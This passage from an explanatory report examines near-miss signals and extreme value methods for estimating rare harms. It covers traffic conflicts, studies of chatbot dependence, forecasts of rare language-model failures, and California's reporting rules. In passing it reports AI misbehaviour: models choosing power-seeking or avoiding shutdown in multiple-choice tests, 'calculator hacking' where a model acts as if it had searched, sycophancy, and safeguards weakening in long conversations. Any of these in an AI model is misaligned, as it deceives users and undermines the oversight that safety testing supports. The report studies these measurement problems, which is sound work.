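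Session length is thus partly a measure of exposure, like miles driven, except that a chatbot's safeguards can weaken during the session. Engineers can change how fast they weaken. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that an update improved safe responses in long test conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm, and by 16% for harm to others. The company didn't give the underlying failure rates. If the improvement holds in real use, an hour-long conversation is less dangerous than before, and an operator's old estimate of the risk per hour is out of date.

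The best evidence on heavy use comes from two linked studies by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The first, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), ran classifiers for emotional content over more than three million conversations and looked closely at about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Most of the classifiers flagged few or no conversations for most of these users, but more than half of the conversations for a small number of them.

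The second study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, was a randomised trial. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 completed the trial. Those who spent more time each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less, and reported more emotional dependence and compulsive use, even after the researchers adjusted for their initial scores.

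This doesn't show that the extra time caused the harm. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the conversation topics, but participants chose how long to talk, and people whose lives were getting worse may have talked more. For a warning sign, whether usage time causes harm matters less than whether the two go together, as they did here. However, the study covered a narrow range of use, with an average of 5.3 minutes a day and 28 for the heaviest user. That is far less use than the hundreds of chats a day that Adam Raine's parents allege.

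The significance of time spent also varies by product. For the same daily time, people who used a voice version of ChatGPT reported less emotional dependence than those who typed, though this advantage shrank with heavy use. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, or nearly three hours a day, which is about six times as much as the heaviest user in the trial. A simple limit on hours would therefore flag many people who are using the product for work.

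Hours of use are a weak test for heightened emotional attachment, even among people who chat for company, because so few users show it. Only 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users do. Even if all of them were among the heaviest tenth of users, they would make up only 1.5% of that tenth.

Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 young adults, of whom 74 considered themselves dependent on chatbots. These 74 used chatbots more often than the others and were more likely to say that their use had grown. The researchers suggest that frequency and growth may be better indicators than session length. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) similarly argues that regulators should look at how a person's use changes over many sessions. Session length can also miss heavy use, because someone who opens a new chat every ten minutes never has a long session.

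Even a rising trend doesn't show what the person has given up. One teenager in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) described using a companion chatbot almost every day while losing sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. An operator could notice messages sent at three in the morning, but it wouldn't know about the missed homework or the lost contact with friends.

The signal is so weak that it justifies only mild responses. ChatGPT suggests a break during very long sessions, which barely inconveniences a programmer or novelist. But if users respond by starting a new chat, average session length will fall while their total use stays the same. To find out whether the suggestion helps, an operator would have to track each person's total use and ask a sample of users how they are doing.

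Heavy use is also easy to mistake for success. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that people who interacted more intensively with a companion chatbot were more likely to still be using it at a follow-up, but that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being. OpenAI says it doesn't judge ChatGPT by how much time people spend using it, but the sycophantic GPT-4o update made trial users return more often.

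### What each behaviour can detect

| Behaviour | What it can detect | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving | Failures bad enough to make people give up, especially just after an error | Whether a user who left without an error was satisfied |
| Rephrasing or correcting | Misunderstandings and visible faults, often with the remedy | False answers that the user believes, and failures after which the user leaves |
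| Interrupting | Actions that a watchful user sees going wrong | Mistakes that the user misses or finds out about later |
| Staying much longer or returning more often | Possible dependence, and conversations in which safeguards may have weakened | Whether the person is absorbed in useful work or being harmed |

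## Estimating rare harms from near misses with extreme value theory

The signals described so far can rank risks and reveal changes, but they don't give an expected number of crashes or injuries. Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics for estimating such numbers, even for events worse than any recorded. Engineers use it to design flood defences. A town may want a wall that would hold back the worst flood in 500 years but have only 60 years of river records. Its engineers measure how quickly floods become rarer as they get higher, then extend that pattern to heights above any in the records.

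For traffic, analysts measure closeness to a collision instead of the river's height. They often use time-to-collision (TTC), the seconds left before two vehicles would collide at their present speed and path. They reverse its sign so that more dangerous encounters have higher values. A minimum TTC of 1.5 seconds becomes −1.5, one of 0.2 seconds becomes −0.2, and a crash has a value of zero. Analysts don't need crash records for this calculation, as they do for the multipliers that estimate severe crashes from near-crashes.

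### Reading a crash rate off the tail

In the peaks-over-threshold method, an analyst picks a TTC threshold, keeps only the encounters that fall below it, and fits a curve to how far below it they go. If the threshold is strict enough, the curve has nearly the same form for a wide range of measures:

P(exceed threshold by more than y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale, σ, describes how far beyond the threshold encounters typically go, and the shape, ξ, describes how the tail ends. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), so each further tenth of a second makes an encounter rarer by the same factor. Compared with that case, a positive ξ makes extreme encounters more common, while a negative ξ makes them rarer and ends the tail at y = −σ/ξ, beyond which the formula gives a probability of zero.

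Suppose a hypothetical junction has 200 encounters a month with a TTC under 1.5 seconds, and σ is 0.3 seconds. A crash means a TTC of zero, which is 1.5 seconds below the threshold, so y/σ = 5. If ξ is −0.1, the chance that one of these encounters ends in a crash is (1 − 0.5)^10, or about one in 1,000. Multiplying by 200 gives about 0.2 crashes a month. The table shows how this estimate changes with ξ.

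| ξ | Encounters under 1 second | Encounters under 0.5 seconds | Crashes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38 | 7 | 1.3 |
| −0.1 | 32 | 3 | 0.2 |
| −0.2 | 26 | 1 | 0 |

Depending on the shape parameter ξ, the estimate from the same 200 near misses is a crash every three weeks, a crash every five months, or no crashes at all. The estimate is no crashes when ξ is −0.2 because the tail then ends exactly 1.5 seconds beyond the threshold, where a crash begins. This does not show that crashes at the junction are impossible.

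A month of data isn't enough to tell which row is right. The three curves differ by only a few encounters under 0.5 seconds, and chance could produce that difference. With 200 encounters, the standard error of ξ is about 0.06, so an analyst whose best estimate was −0.1 couldn't rule out either 0 or −0.2. A year of data would narrow the 95% interval to roughly 0.1 to 0.4 crashes a month, if nothing about the junction changed.

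The choice of threshold also matters. A loose threshold includes ordinary driving, which may follow a different pattern from dangerous encounters, while a strict one leaves too few events to fit. Analysts usually try a range of thresholds and look for one near which the estimates are stable. Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025), in *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, avoided choosing a threshold by using the other common method, block maxima. This method divides the record into blocks, such as traffic-light cycles, and fits a related curve to the worst encounter in each. It discards some useful data because a block with three very close calls contributes only one.

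In *The effect of data transformation on the severe event prediction*, Chen, Johnsson and D'Agostino (2025) used Swedish data to compare several ways of turning closeness into a score, and found that the choice affects the result. For example, reversing the sign of TTC puts a crash at zero, while taking its reciprocal puts a crash at infinity. The two scores rank encounters identically, but their tails have different shapes.

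Because crash estimates vary so much, *Freeway safety estimation using extreme value theory approaches* (2014) recommended comparing roads by return level instead. A return level is the severity that an encounter is expected to exceed once in a given period. At the invented junction, all three values of ξ imply that about one encounter a day has a TTC below 0.9 to 1.0 seconds. This figure is stable because it lies within the range of the data, but for the same reason it doesn't predict the number of crashes.

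### Tests against recorded crashes

Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006), in *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*, tested the method on right-angle collisions at 12 junctions with traffic lights. They compared estimates from eight hours of observation with historical crash records. At seven of the junctions, the estimate fell within the confidence interval around the recorded crash rate, but the estimates were very uncertain because the observation period was so short. A simulation suggested that three to six weeks of observation would give about the same precision as four years of crash counts, which would save years if the method is sound.

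*Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*, which proposed the same kind of estimate from post-encroachment times, found two automatic video systems too inaccurate, so its researchers measured closeness by going through the recordings frame by frame. Software can now do this. In *A bi-level framework for real-time crash risk forecasting* (2024), Hussain, Ali and colleagues used it to extract rear-end conflicts from four days of daytime video at each of three junctions in Queensland, Australia. Their average crash estimates fell within the confidence intervals of the recorded crashes. *Opposing-through crash risk forecasting* (2025) reports the same result for collisions between turning and oncoming vehicles, using 97 hours of video.

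Falling within the interval is a lenient test, because junctions have so few crashes that the intervals are wide. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) provides enough detail to show how lenient it is. The study simulated a weekday rush hour five times at each of five junctions in Leeds, England, fitted the tail of the negated TTC, and compared the results with police records for 2021 to 2023. A machine-learning model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic from 19 countries controlled the simulated vehicles.

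When Liu and colleagues fitted each simulated hour separately and averaged the results, all five estimates fell within the 95% intervals. The average error was 0.61 crashes a year, about half the average recorded rate of 1.13. The estimate for the most dangerous junction was 4.25 crashes a year, compared with 2.67 recorded, and the estimate for another was 0.24, compared with 0.67 recorded.

But a guess of 1.2 crashes a year for every junction would also have fallen within all five intervals, with an average error of 0.65. Making that guess would have required knowing roughly how many crashes such junctions have, which the extreme value method doesn't require. The method also identified the most dangerous junction, which a uniform guess can't do. With only five junctions, though, this is modest evidence.

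The results were sensitive to ξ here too. At one junction, estimates of ξ ranged from −0.42 to −0.04 across five simulations of the same hour. When the researchers combined the five hours before fitting, the average error fell slightly, to 0.56, but two of the five estimates fell below their intervals. Both were close to zero, although the junctions had 1 and 0.67 recorded crashes a year.

The calculation also scaled up one rush hour to a full year, which should overestimate the yearly total, while the recorded total is too low because it counts only police-reported crashes. Both errors should make the estimate higher than the recorded total, so the good match may depend partly on other errors that offset them, such as simulated drivers having too few close calls.

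The same simulation shows why analysts extrapolate from near misses instead of counting simulated crashes. The machine-learning drivers crashed at a rate equivalent to 47,304 crashes a year at the junction that really had 2.67, and they didn't crash at all at some of the others. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model reproduced near misses much more realistically than crashes because its training data contained many near misses but hardly any crashes. A traditional simulator, whose drivers follow fixed rules, produced no useful estimates on its default settings.

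Even when the predicted number of crashes matches the observed total, the causes could differ. Jonasson and Rootzén (2014), in *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies*, used extreme value methods to check whether the crashes in the 100-Car study looked like more extreme versions of its near-crashes. They found a severe discrepancy for drivers who hit the vehicle ahead. This fits the earlier finding that most of these drivers hadn't tried to avoid the crash, whereas every driver in the matching near-crashes had. A tail fitted to drivers who brake late describes how often late braking fails, but it may contain little information about drivers who never brake.

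Operators of automated cars would face the same problem if their worst crashes came from objects the software never detected. Checking for this requires crash records. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) fitted an extreme value model to sensor data from Waymo's cars. The data were anonymous and couldn't be matched to crashes, so the researchers could compare the model's predictions only with other near misses.

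### Elicitation probabilities

Recording only whether a chatbot gave dangerous instructions doesn't show how close a test came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this closeness, so even a test with no bad answers can contain near misses to extrapolate from. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal 999 times and a dangerous answer once. The query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the behaviour of interest, is then 0.001.

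The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, wanted to forecast three things from a small test:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among all the queries that users will send.
- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%.
- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one bad answer when the chatbot answers every query once.

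Aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is very dangerous. If users send 100,000 queries and each has one chance in 100,000 of producing a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is about 1 − e^(−1), or 63%.

To forecast the worst queries, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p and has no upper limit, so extending a straight line fitted to it never gives a probability above 1. They then assume that the scores have a Gumbel tail, one of the three types that extreme value theory allows, which corresponds to ξ = 0 in the peaks-over-threshold formula. The number of queries above a given score then falls by a constant factor for each fixed increase in score, so plotting the logarithm of that number against the score gives a straight line.

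Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability p of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least one in 10,000. The value of −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5, as the number of queries rises tenfold. If this pattern continues, −ln p will fall to 6.1 for the worst query in 10,000 and 4.1 for the worst in 100,000, which correspond to elicitation probabilities of 0.2% and 1.7%. The forecast is therefore that the worst of 100,000 queries will get a dangerous answer about once in 60 tries, even though the worst query in the test almost always got a safe answer. The real method fits the line to the ten highest scores instead of two points.

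Extreme value theory gives some support for this straight line but doesn't guarantee it. Under the theory, the worst cases of many different distributions follow one of three patterns, but the theory doesn't determine which applies to chatbots. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel pattern partly by analogy with language model training, in which errors shrink predictably as computing power grows. They expected similar regularity because looking through more queries for the worst one is also a kind of search. Fixing the shape in advance avoids the unstable estimates of ξ that trouble traffic researchers, but it biases the estimates if the true shape is different.

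### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiment tested whether a chatbot would reveal information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers had a language model write 100,000 queries about each substance, and used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others would be. They tested two versions of Claude and the underlying models before safety training. For most of the experiment, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because they could calculate it directly without generating thousands of answers.

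The table gives typical errors as multiples of the true value, converted from the average error in the logarithm. The baseline is a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of concentrating on the highest ones.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 50 times | 250 times |
| Behaviour frequency | 6 to 7 times | 2,000 to 11,000 times |
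| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 20 times | 330 times |

Many of the probabilities were so small that a 50-fold error, such as mistaking one in a trillion for one in 50 trillion, makes little practical difference. The average absolute error in worst-query risk was below 0.02. In 72% of cases the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value, and this rose to 86% when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. An underestimate could lead a company to release an unsafe model, and the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

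The probability of one exact sentence is an imperfect measure of danger because a chatbot could give the same information in other words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers generated at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and searched them for a key ingredient or step. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly identified whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

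Jones and colleagues also forecast misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding being shut down. They varied the instructions a business might give Claude when setting it up as, say, a sales or medical assistant, then gave it multiple-choice questions, without writing any attacks. Their estimates of how many sets of instructions would lead to a misaligned choice were typically off by a factor of 11, compared with a factor of more than 10,000 for the baseline. However, a model's choice between two written options may not show how it would behave when it can take real actions.

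These forecasts covered at most three orders of magnitude. A company that tests 1,000 queries and then serves a billion a day would have to extrapolate across six. The researchers expect the method to work over longer ranges, but checking a forecast for a billion queries would require generating that many or using records from a real deployment.

### Forecasts made before release

OpenAI has compared pre-release forecasts with what happened in real use, though with a simpler method that doesn't extrapolate. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying information, and had a new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, they ran the same checks on the new model's real conversations. The study used about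 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the strongest evidence because the researchers fixed them before looking at the results, whereas they analysed the earlier releases afterwards. Across three of the releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the forecasts predicted the direction of change correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that caused trouble before, cover only disallowed content categories. In those categories, they predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, compared with 92% for the new method.

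For GPT-5.4, however, the method was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was closer than this assumption for only three of the nine rates that had changed by less than a factor of 1.5, but for eight of the 11 that had changed more.

The largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues traced most of this error to differences between the simulated software and the real service. They calculated that with a perfect copy of the service, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The model was the same in both settings, so a model's failure rate can evidently depend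 heavily on the tools around it.

The simulation can measure only behaviour that is common enough to appear in it. OpenAI tried the method on about 100,000 public conversations and could detect misbehaviour at rates down to 0.001%, or one case in the sample. By the rule of three, a type of misbehaviour needs a true rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample that size. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has only about a 10% chance of including it.

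Jones and colleagues forecast rare failures but didn't check the forecasts against real use. Williams and colleagues did check theirs, but couldn't cover the rarest failures. A natural next step would be to calculate elicitation probabilities for real conversations before a release, extrapolate to the traffic expected in the first month, and compare the result with that month's records.

Instead of extrapolating, an operator can test risky conversations more heavily. Suppose that a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, and only in those about medicine doses, which make up one conversation in 1,000. The failure rate within this group is one in 10,000, so simulating a million conversations about medicine doses should produce about 100 failures. Dividing the observed rate by 1,000 gives the overall rate. This method requires no assumption about the shape of a tail, but the operator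 has to know where the failures are concentrated, and the estimate will omit any that occur elsewhere.

### When the conditions change

Extreme value forecasts assume that the future will resemble the period the data came from, but traffic changes with the seasons. In *Transferability and seasonality in extreme value theory applications to road safety*, Orsini, Gecchele and colleagues found that models of an Italian motorway worked well on similar stretches of road, but that models fitted to data from a short continuous period could greatly overestimate or underestimate rear-end collisions. An operator could reduce this error by spreading the same number of observation days across the year.

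Chatbot use can change within weeks. Williams and colleagues found that the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more during a single model's deployment than between one model and the next, partly because OpenAI adjusted the model's instructions. Drivers don't look for ways to crash, but people who want dangerous information from a chatbot search for queries that work and share them. Jones and colleagues assumed that test and deployment queries came from the same source, so a new type of attack could make failures much more common than they forecast.

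The scenario-mix error can also distort the tail, because the most common kind of conflict dominates the fitted curve. Similarly, a curve fitted mainly to clumsy requests for dangerous information may poorly represent the few written by experts. Analysts can fit each kind separately, but this leaves fewer extreme events for each curve.

### What counts as close for a conversation

A TTC of zero means that two vehicles have touched, even if gently, whereas an elicitation probability of 1 means only that the chatbot is certain to give a bad answer. Whether that answer hurts anyone depends on who asked, whether they believed it, what they did next and whether somebody stopped them.

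In an invented example, a million people ask a chatbot about the dose of a medicine. It tells one in 10,000 of them a dangerous dose, one in ten of those people takes it, and one in five of those who take it is seriously injured. An update then halves the number of dangerous answers but makes all answers sound more authoritative, so a quarter of the people told a dangerous dose take it.

| | Before | After |
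|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answers | 100 | 50 |
| People who act on them | 10 | 12.5 |
| Serious injuries | 2 | 2.5 |

A perfect forecast of dangerous answers would have shown a 50% improvement even though injuries rose by 25%. Estimating injuries would require data on what people do after a conversation, which chatbot companies usually don't have.

The elicitation probability is still a useful measure of how close the chatbot itself came to failing. If someone in distress gets a good reply, but the operator reruns the same conversation 100 times and gets 20 dangerous replies, the good reply was lucky and the conversation was a near miss. If all 100 replies are good, the chatbot probably handled the situation reliably. An operator could run this check on every conversation that its classifiers flag. It would find weaknesses that reviewers of the original replies would overlook, because those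 replies were fine.

Reruns of a single reply may miss dangers that build up over a long conversation, in which each answer affects what the user writes next. Operators could have another model play the user and continue the conversation, but the result would depend on how realistically that model behaved.

The scale of a classifier's risk score is arbitrary, although the score is convenient because operators already have one for each message. A message that scores 99% isn't twice as close to a death as one that scores 49.5%, and no score corresponds to the death itself. An analyst could fit an extreme value distribution to the highest scores and forecast how often a message will score above 99.9%, but forecasting deaths would require records of how often people whose messages scored that high died. Extreme value theory is attractive mainly because it doesn't need records of the harm.

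The definition of a bad answer can matter as much as the measure of closeness. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimated expected failures by multiplying a model's failure rate by the number of queries, under several definitions of failure. The broader definitions also counted gibberish and answers that merely failed to refuse. The gap between models changed with the definition. A company could therefore report a large drop in expected failures that came mostly from fewer garbled answers, with no change in the number of answers that could injure someone.

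## Reporting rules in California: braking events for cars, crisis referrals for chatbots

Most of the signals described so far stay inside the companies that record them, but two California rules require companies to report some of them to the state. Rules that the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted on 28 April 2026 require companies that test automated vehicles to report hard braking as well as crashes. SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, requires operators to report, starting in July 2027, how often they refer users to a crisis service.

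| | Braking events | Crisis referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Companies testing automated vehicles | Operators of companion chatbots |
| How often | Monthly | Yearly |
| What they report | Details of each event | One total, plus descriptions of their safety protocols |
| Exposure | Miles driven | None |
| Publication | The braking rule doesn't require it | The state must post the data online |

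### Why the state dropped disengagement reports

Under the earlier rules, companies testing automated vehicles reported once a year how often automated driving switched off because the technology had failed or the test driver had to take over for safety. In April 2025, the California DMV proposed changes that would have made these reports monthly and included every time a test driver switched the system off because it seemed appropriate. The DMV's draft *Express Terms* shows the proposal together with the later changes.

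Companies objected that drivers often disengage for routine reasons. The objection is reasonable, because the number of disengagements depends on how nervous and attentive the driver is as well as on the software. The California DMV then dropped the reports, writing in its final statement of reasons that it no longer considers disengagements "the most meaningful metric" of safety.

Companies instead report different events depending on whether the vehicle has a test driver. For vehicles with a test driver, they report each time the driver took over because of a system failure, meaning a malfunction that stops the automated driving system from reliably doing its part of the driving. For vehicles without one, they report immobilisations, in which the vehicle stops in an active travel lane, can't continue, and needs someone to retrieve or drive it. They also report braking events, crashes and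 miles for both types of vehicle.

The new category of system failures may leave out some of the most useful disengagements. Suppose a test car's sensors and computers are working, but the software misjudges a cyclist's path and the driver grabs the wheel. This was a disengagement under the old rule. Under the new one, it counts only if the company treats the misjudgement as a malfunction, though the definition also includes "degraded" performance, which might cover it. In a December 2025 letter, the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency wrote that the new term "appears to be entirely subjective" (SFMTA, 2025). The DMV could have kept the reporting requirement for takeovers that prevent a crash, which are the clearest near misses in testing, and dropped it only for routine ones.

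The number of immobilisations also depends heavily on how they are defined. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services, that its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. The commission counts any stop of that length in which the car can't proceed without outside help, including advice from a remote worker. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. The DMV's definition covers only cars that someone has to retrieve or drive, so at most 63 of the 1,593 stops would have counted. Waymo argued that the larger number was also a poor measure of its effect on traffic, because it included ordinary waits in congestion.

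### What counts as a braking event

Under section 227.66 of the California DMV's adopted rules, a braking event occurs when the automated driving system slows the vehicle by at least 3 m/s and brakes harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a posted speed limit of at least 35 mph.

The 2025 proposal covered all public roads and would have counted braking of at least 0.5 g (4.9 m/s²) that cut the vehicle's speed by 7 mph (3.1 m/s) within one second. The table applies both definitions to invented cases in which the vehicle brakes at a constant rate. The first four cases happen on a road with a 45 mph limit.

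| Braking | Speed lost | 2025 proposal | Adopted rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² for 0.4 s | 3.2 m/s | Counts | Too short |
| 5.5 m/s² for 0.5 s | 2.75 m/s | Too little speed lost | Too little speed lost |
| 6.5 m/s² for 0.5 s | 3.25 m/s | Counts | Counts |
| 4.95 m/s² for 2 s | 9.9 m/s | Counts | Too gentle |
| 8 m/s² for 1 s on a road with a 25 mph limit | 8 m/s | Counts | Speed limit too low |

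The first case shows that a sharp jab of the brakes can fall outside the adopted rule even though it slows the car enough. Such cases may be uncommon, because braking force takes time to build up and release, which tends to make a hard stop last longer than half a second.

The DMV said that the original version could have produced too many reports of harmless or even commendable manoeuvres and misled the public about safety. It limited the rule to faster roads because it considered unexpected braking more likely to cause a collision there. The studies that link hard braking to crashes used lower thresholds, such as Google's 3 m/s², so they don't directly show how well California's count would track crash risk.

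San Francisco supported braking reports as an early indicator of crash risk but objected to the speed limit condition. The city has almost no roads other than freeways with a limit of 35 mph or more, so SFMTA expected companies to report hardly any braking in San Francisco, even though they had done more automated driving there than anywhere else in the state. Pedestrians and cyclists are also most exposed on slower streets. The city pointed out that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety tests cars' pedestrian crash prevention at 12 and 25 mph, and asked the DMV to include any braking for a vulnerable road user, whatever the speed limit.

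The city's argument is strong because all four collisions in the federal Zoox investigation involved vulnerable road users, and a filter that removes most city streets could hide a similar pattern. The DMV could have limited the number of reports by raising the braking threshold on slow roads instead of excluding those roads.

### What each report contains

For every braking event, the company must give:

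- the date and time
- the vehicle identification number
- the latitude and longitude
- the type of object that triggered the braking
- the distance to that object and the closing speed
- the total speed lost
- the highest braking rate, averaged over half a second.

An analyst can use the distance and closing speed in these reports to calculate time-to-collision and the required deceleration, which makes the reports much more useful than a simple count. Suppose two cars both brake at 7 m/s² for a vehicle ahead. One is 40 metres away and closing at 10 m/s, so it has four seconds before a collision and needs to brake at only 1.25 m/s². The other is 15 metres away and closing at 14 m/s, so it has about one second and needs to brake at 6.5 m/s². The first car may have overreacted, unless the vehicle ahead was also braking. The second had to brake hard, and the analyst would want to know why it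 hadn't slowed earlier.

The object type is less reliable. The California DMV's *Braking Event Reporting Template* (2025) defines it as the type of object that the automated driving system perceived, with "no recognized object" as one option. If the software mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian and brakes, the company reports a vulnerable road user. After companies complained that identifying the real object would require laborious manual review, the DMV chose fields that they can fill in automatically. An analyst can therefore find some needless braking by searching for events with "no recognized object", but will miss cases in which the software detected an object that wasn't there.

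The reports also omit the software version, which the DMV had planned to collect for disengagements in 2025. Without it, an analyst who sees braking events increase in March can't easily tell whether a new release caused the change. The DMV can ask companies for more information about particular events, but it has to notice the pattern first.

Companies report braking only if it happened, so a company whose software held back emergency braking, as Uber's did in Tempe, could file a crash report but no braking report.

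### Which driving the reports leave out

Braking reports cover only vehicles on testing permits. They exclude vehicles operating under a deployment permit, which a company needs to charge passengers. For scale, the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that companies drove just over 9 million test miles in California in the year to November 2025. It also reports that Waymo, which has a deployment permit, drove 61.5 million miles there between 2023 and September 2025, more than half of them with passengers.

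The California DMV's instructions to companies, *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), list no braking report for deployment, and the committee's paper also describes braking reports as covering testing only. The DMV confused matters by telling commenters in one reply that these reports continue during deployment. Companies do still report crashes, immobilisations and miles for deployed robotaxis.

The exclusion is hard to justify on safety grounds. A car can develop a braking problem after a software update at any stage. A deployed fleet encounters far more people and would also drive enough miles to detect a change quickly.

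Mileage reports should make it possible to calculate braking events per mile. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority argued for this in June 2025 (SFCTA, 2025). But companies report miles on all public roads, while braking events count only on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph.

In an invented example, a company has one reportable event for every 1,000 miles on these faster roads. It drives 100,000 test miles a month, half of them on faster roads, and reports 50 events. It then moves most of its testing into the city, so that only 20,000 of its 100,000 miles are on faster roads, and reports 20 events. Its apparent rate falls by 60%, although its cars brake as they did before. San Francisco asked for separate mileage for each county and large city, which would have helped, but the DMV did not adopt this. A split by speed limit would solve the problem more directly.

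The Silicon Valley Leadership Group (SVLG), a business association, raised a different objection, that nobody had established comparable figures for trucks with human drivers, so braking data couldn't show whether automated trucks were safer. This is a fair criticism of comparisons with human drivers, but it matters much less when comparing one company's trucks before and after a software change, because the company's own record provides the baseline. Volkswagen's American arm, by contrast, had suggested harsh braking as one of several better alternatives to disengagements.

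Monthly reporting began on 26 August 2026, so even a complete public record would so far cover only a few months. Section 227.66 doesn't require the DMV to publish the reports. Companies can mark information as confidential, and the public may then get only a redacted version through a records request. In its response to the utilities commission, Waymo chose to disclose the number of stops during the power cut but reserved its right to keep similar data in its regular reports secret.

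Braking reports would also miss a car that smoothly passes a stopped school bus, as Waymo's cars did in Austin. Another part of the new rules may catch some of these violations. Since 1 July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when they see an automated vehicle break a traffic law. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it for priority review. But an officer has to see the violation, and in Austin the evidence came mostly from cameras on the buses. San Francisco asked the DMV to also collect citations from automatic cameras, but the adopted section covers only notices from officers.

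### What SB 243 requires

SB 243 applies to companion chatbots, with several exemptions. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee summarises the legal definition as an AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations.

It isn't clear whether the law covers ChatGPT. An analysis prepared for the California Legislature contrasted services marketed as companions, such as Replika and Character.ai, with general-use models such as ChatGPT. But the law's definition depends on what a chatbot can do, and many people use ChatGPT for company. If the law excludes general-use chatbots, the reports won't cover ChatGPT, which Adam Raine was using before he died.

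When a user expresses suicidal thoughts or talks of self-harm, the operator must show a notice referring them to a crisis service such as a suicide hotline (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026). From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year how many of these notices they issued in the previous calendar year, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*, so the first reports should cover 2026. Operators send the reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, along with their protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts and for preventing the chatbot from raising the subject. The office must post data from the reports on its website, according to Health Law Advisor's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*.

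An earlier version of the bill would have required more informative numbers. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, operators would have had to count how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often a chatbot brought up suicide with a user, and undergo regular outside audits. The first count would have measured a hazard, and the second a possible failure by the chatbot. The final law dropped the audits and replaced both counts with a count of referrals, which measures the operator's response.

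Keeping the count of detections alongside that of referrals would have made both more useful. An operator that detected suicidal thoughts 10,000 times but issued 9,000 notices would have had to explain the other 1,000 cases. Now that operators report only referrals, a total of 9,000 doesn't show whether an operator missed 1,000 people in crisis or 100,000.

### What a rise in referrals could mean

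The number of referrals depends on how many conversations the chatbot has, how many of them include suicidal thoughts, how many of those the software detects, and how often it raises a false alarm. In the invented example below, a service starts with 10 million conversations a year, 0.1% of which include suicidal thoughts. The software detects 60% of these and wrongly issues a referral in 0.05% of conversations without suicidal thoughts, with no more than one referral per conversation.

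| What changes | Conversations with suicidal thoughts | Referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | 11,000 |
| The number of conversations doubles | 20,000 | 22,000 |
| The share with suicidal thoughts doubles | 20,000 | 17,000 |
| Detection improves from 60% to 90% | 10,000 | 14,000 |
| The false alarm rate doubles | 10,000 | 16,000 |

The number of referrals would be almost the same whether distress among users doubled or false alarms doubled. Better detection also raises the total, although it makes users safer. Readers can't tell from the reported total alone which of these caused an increase.

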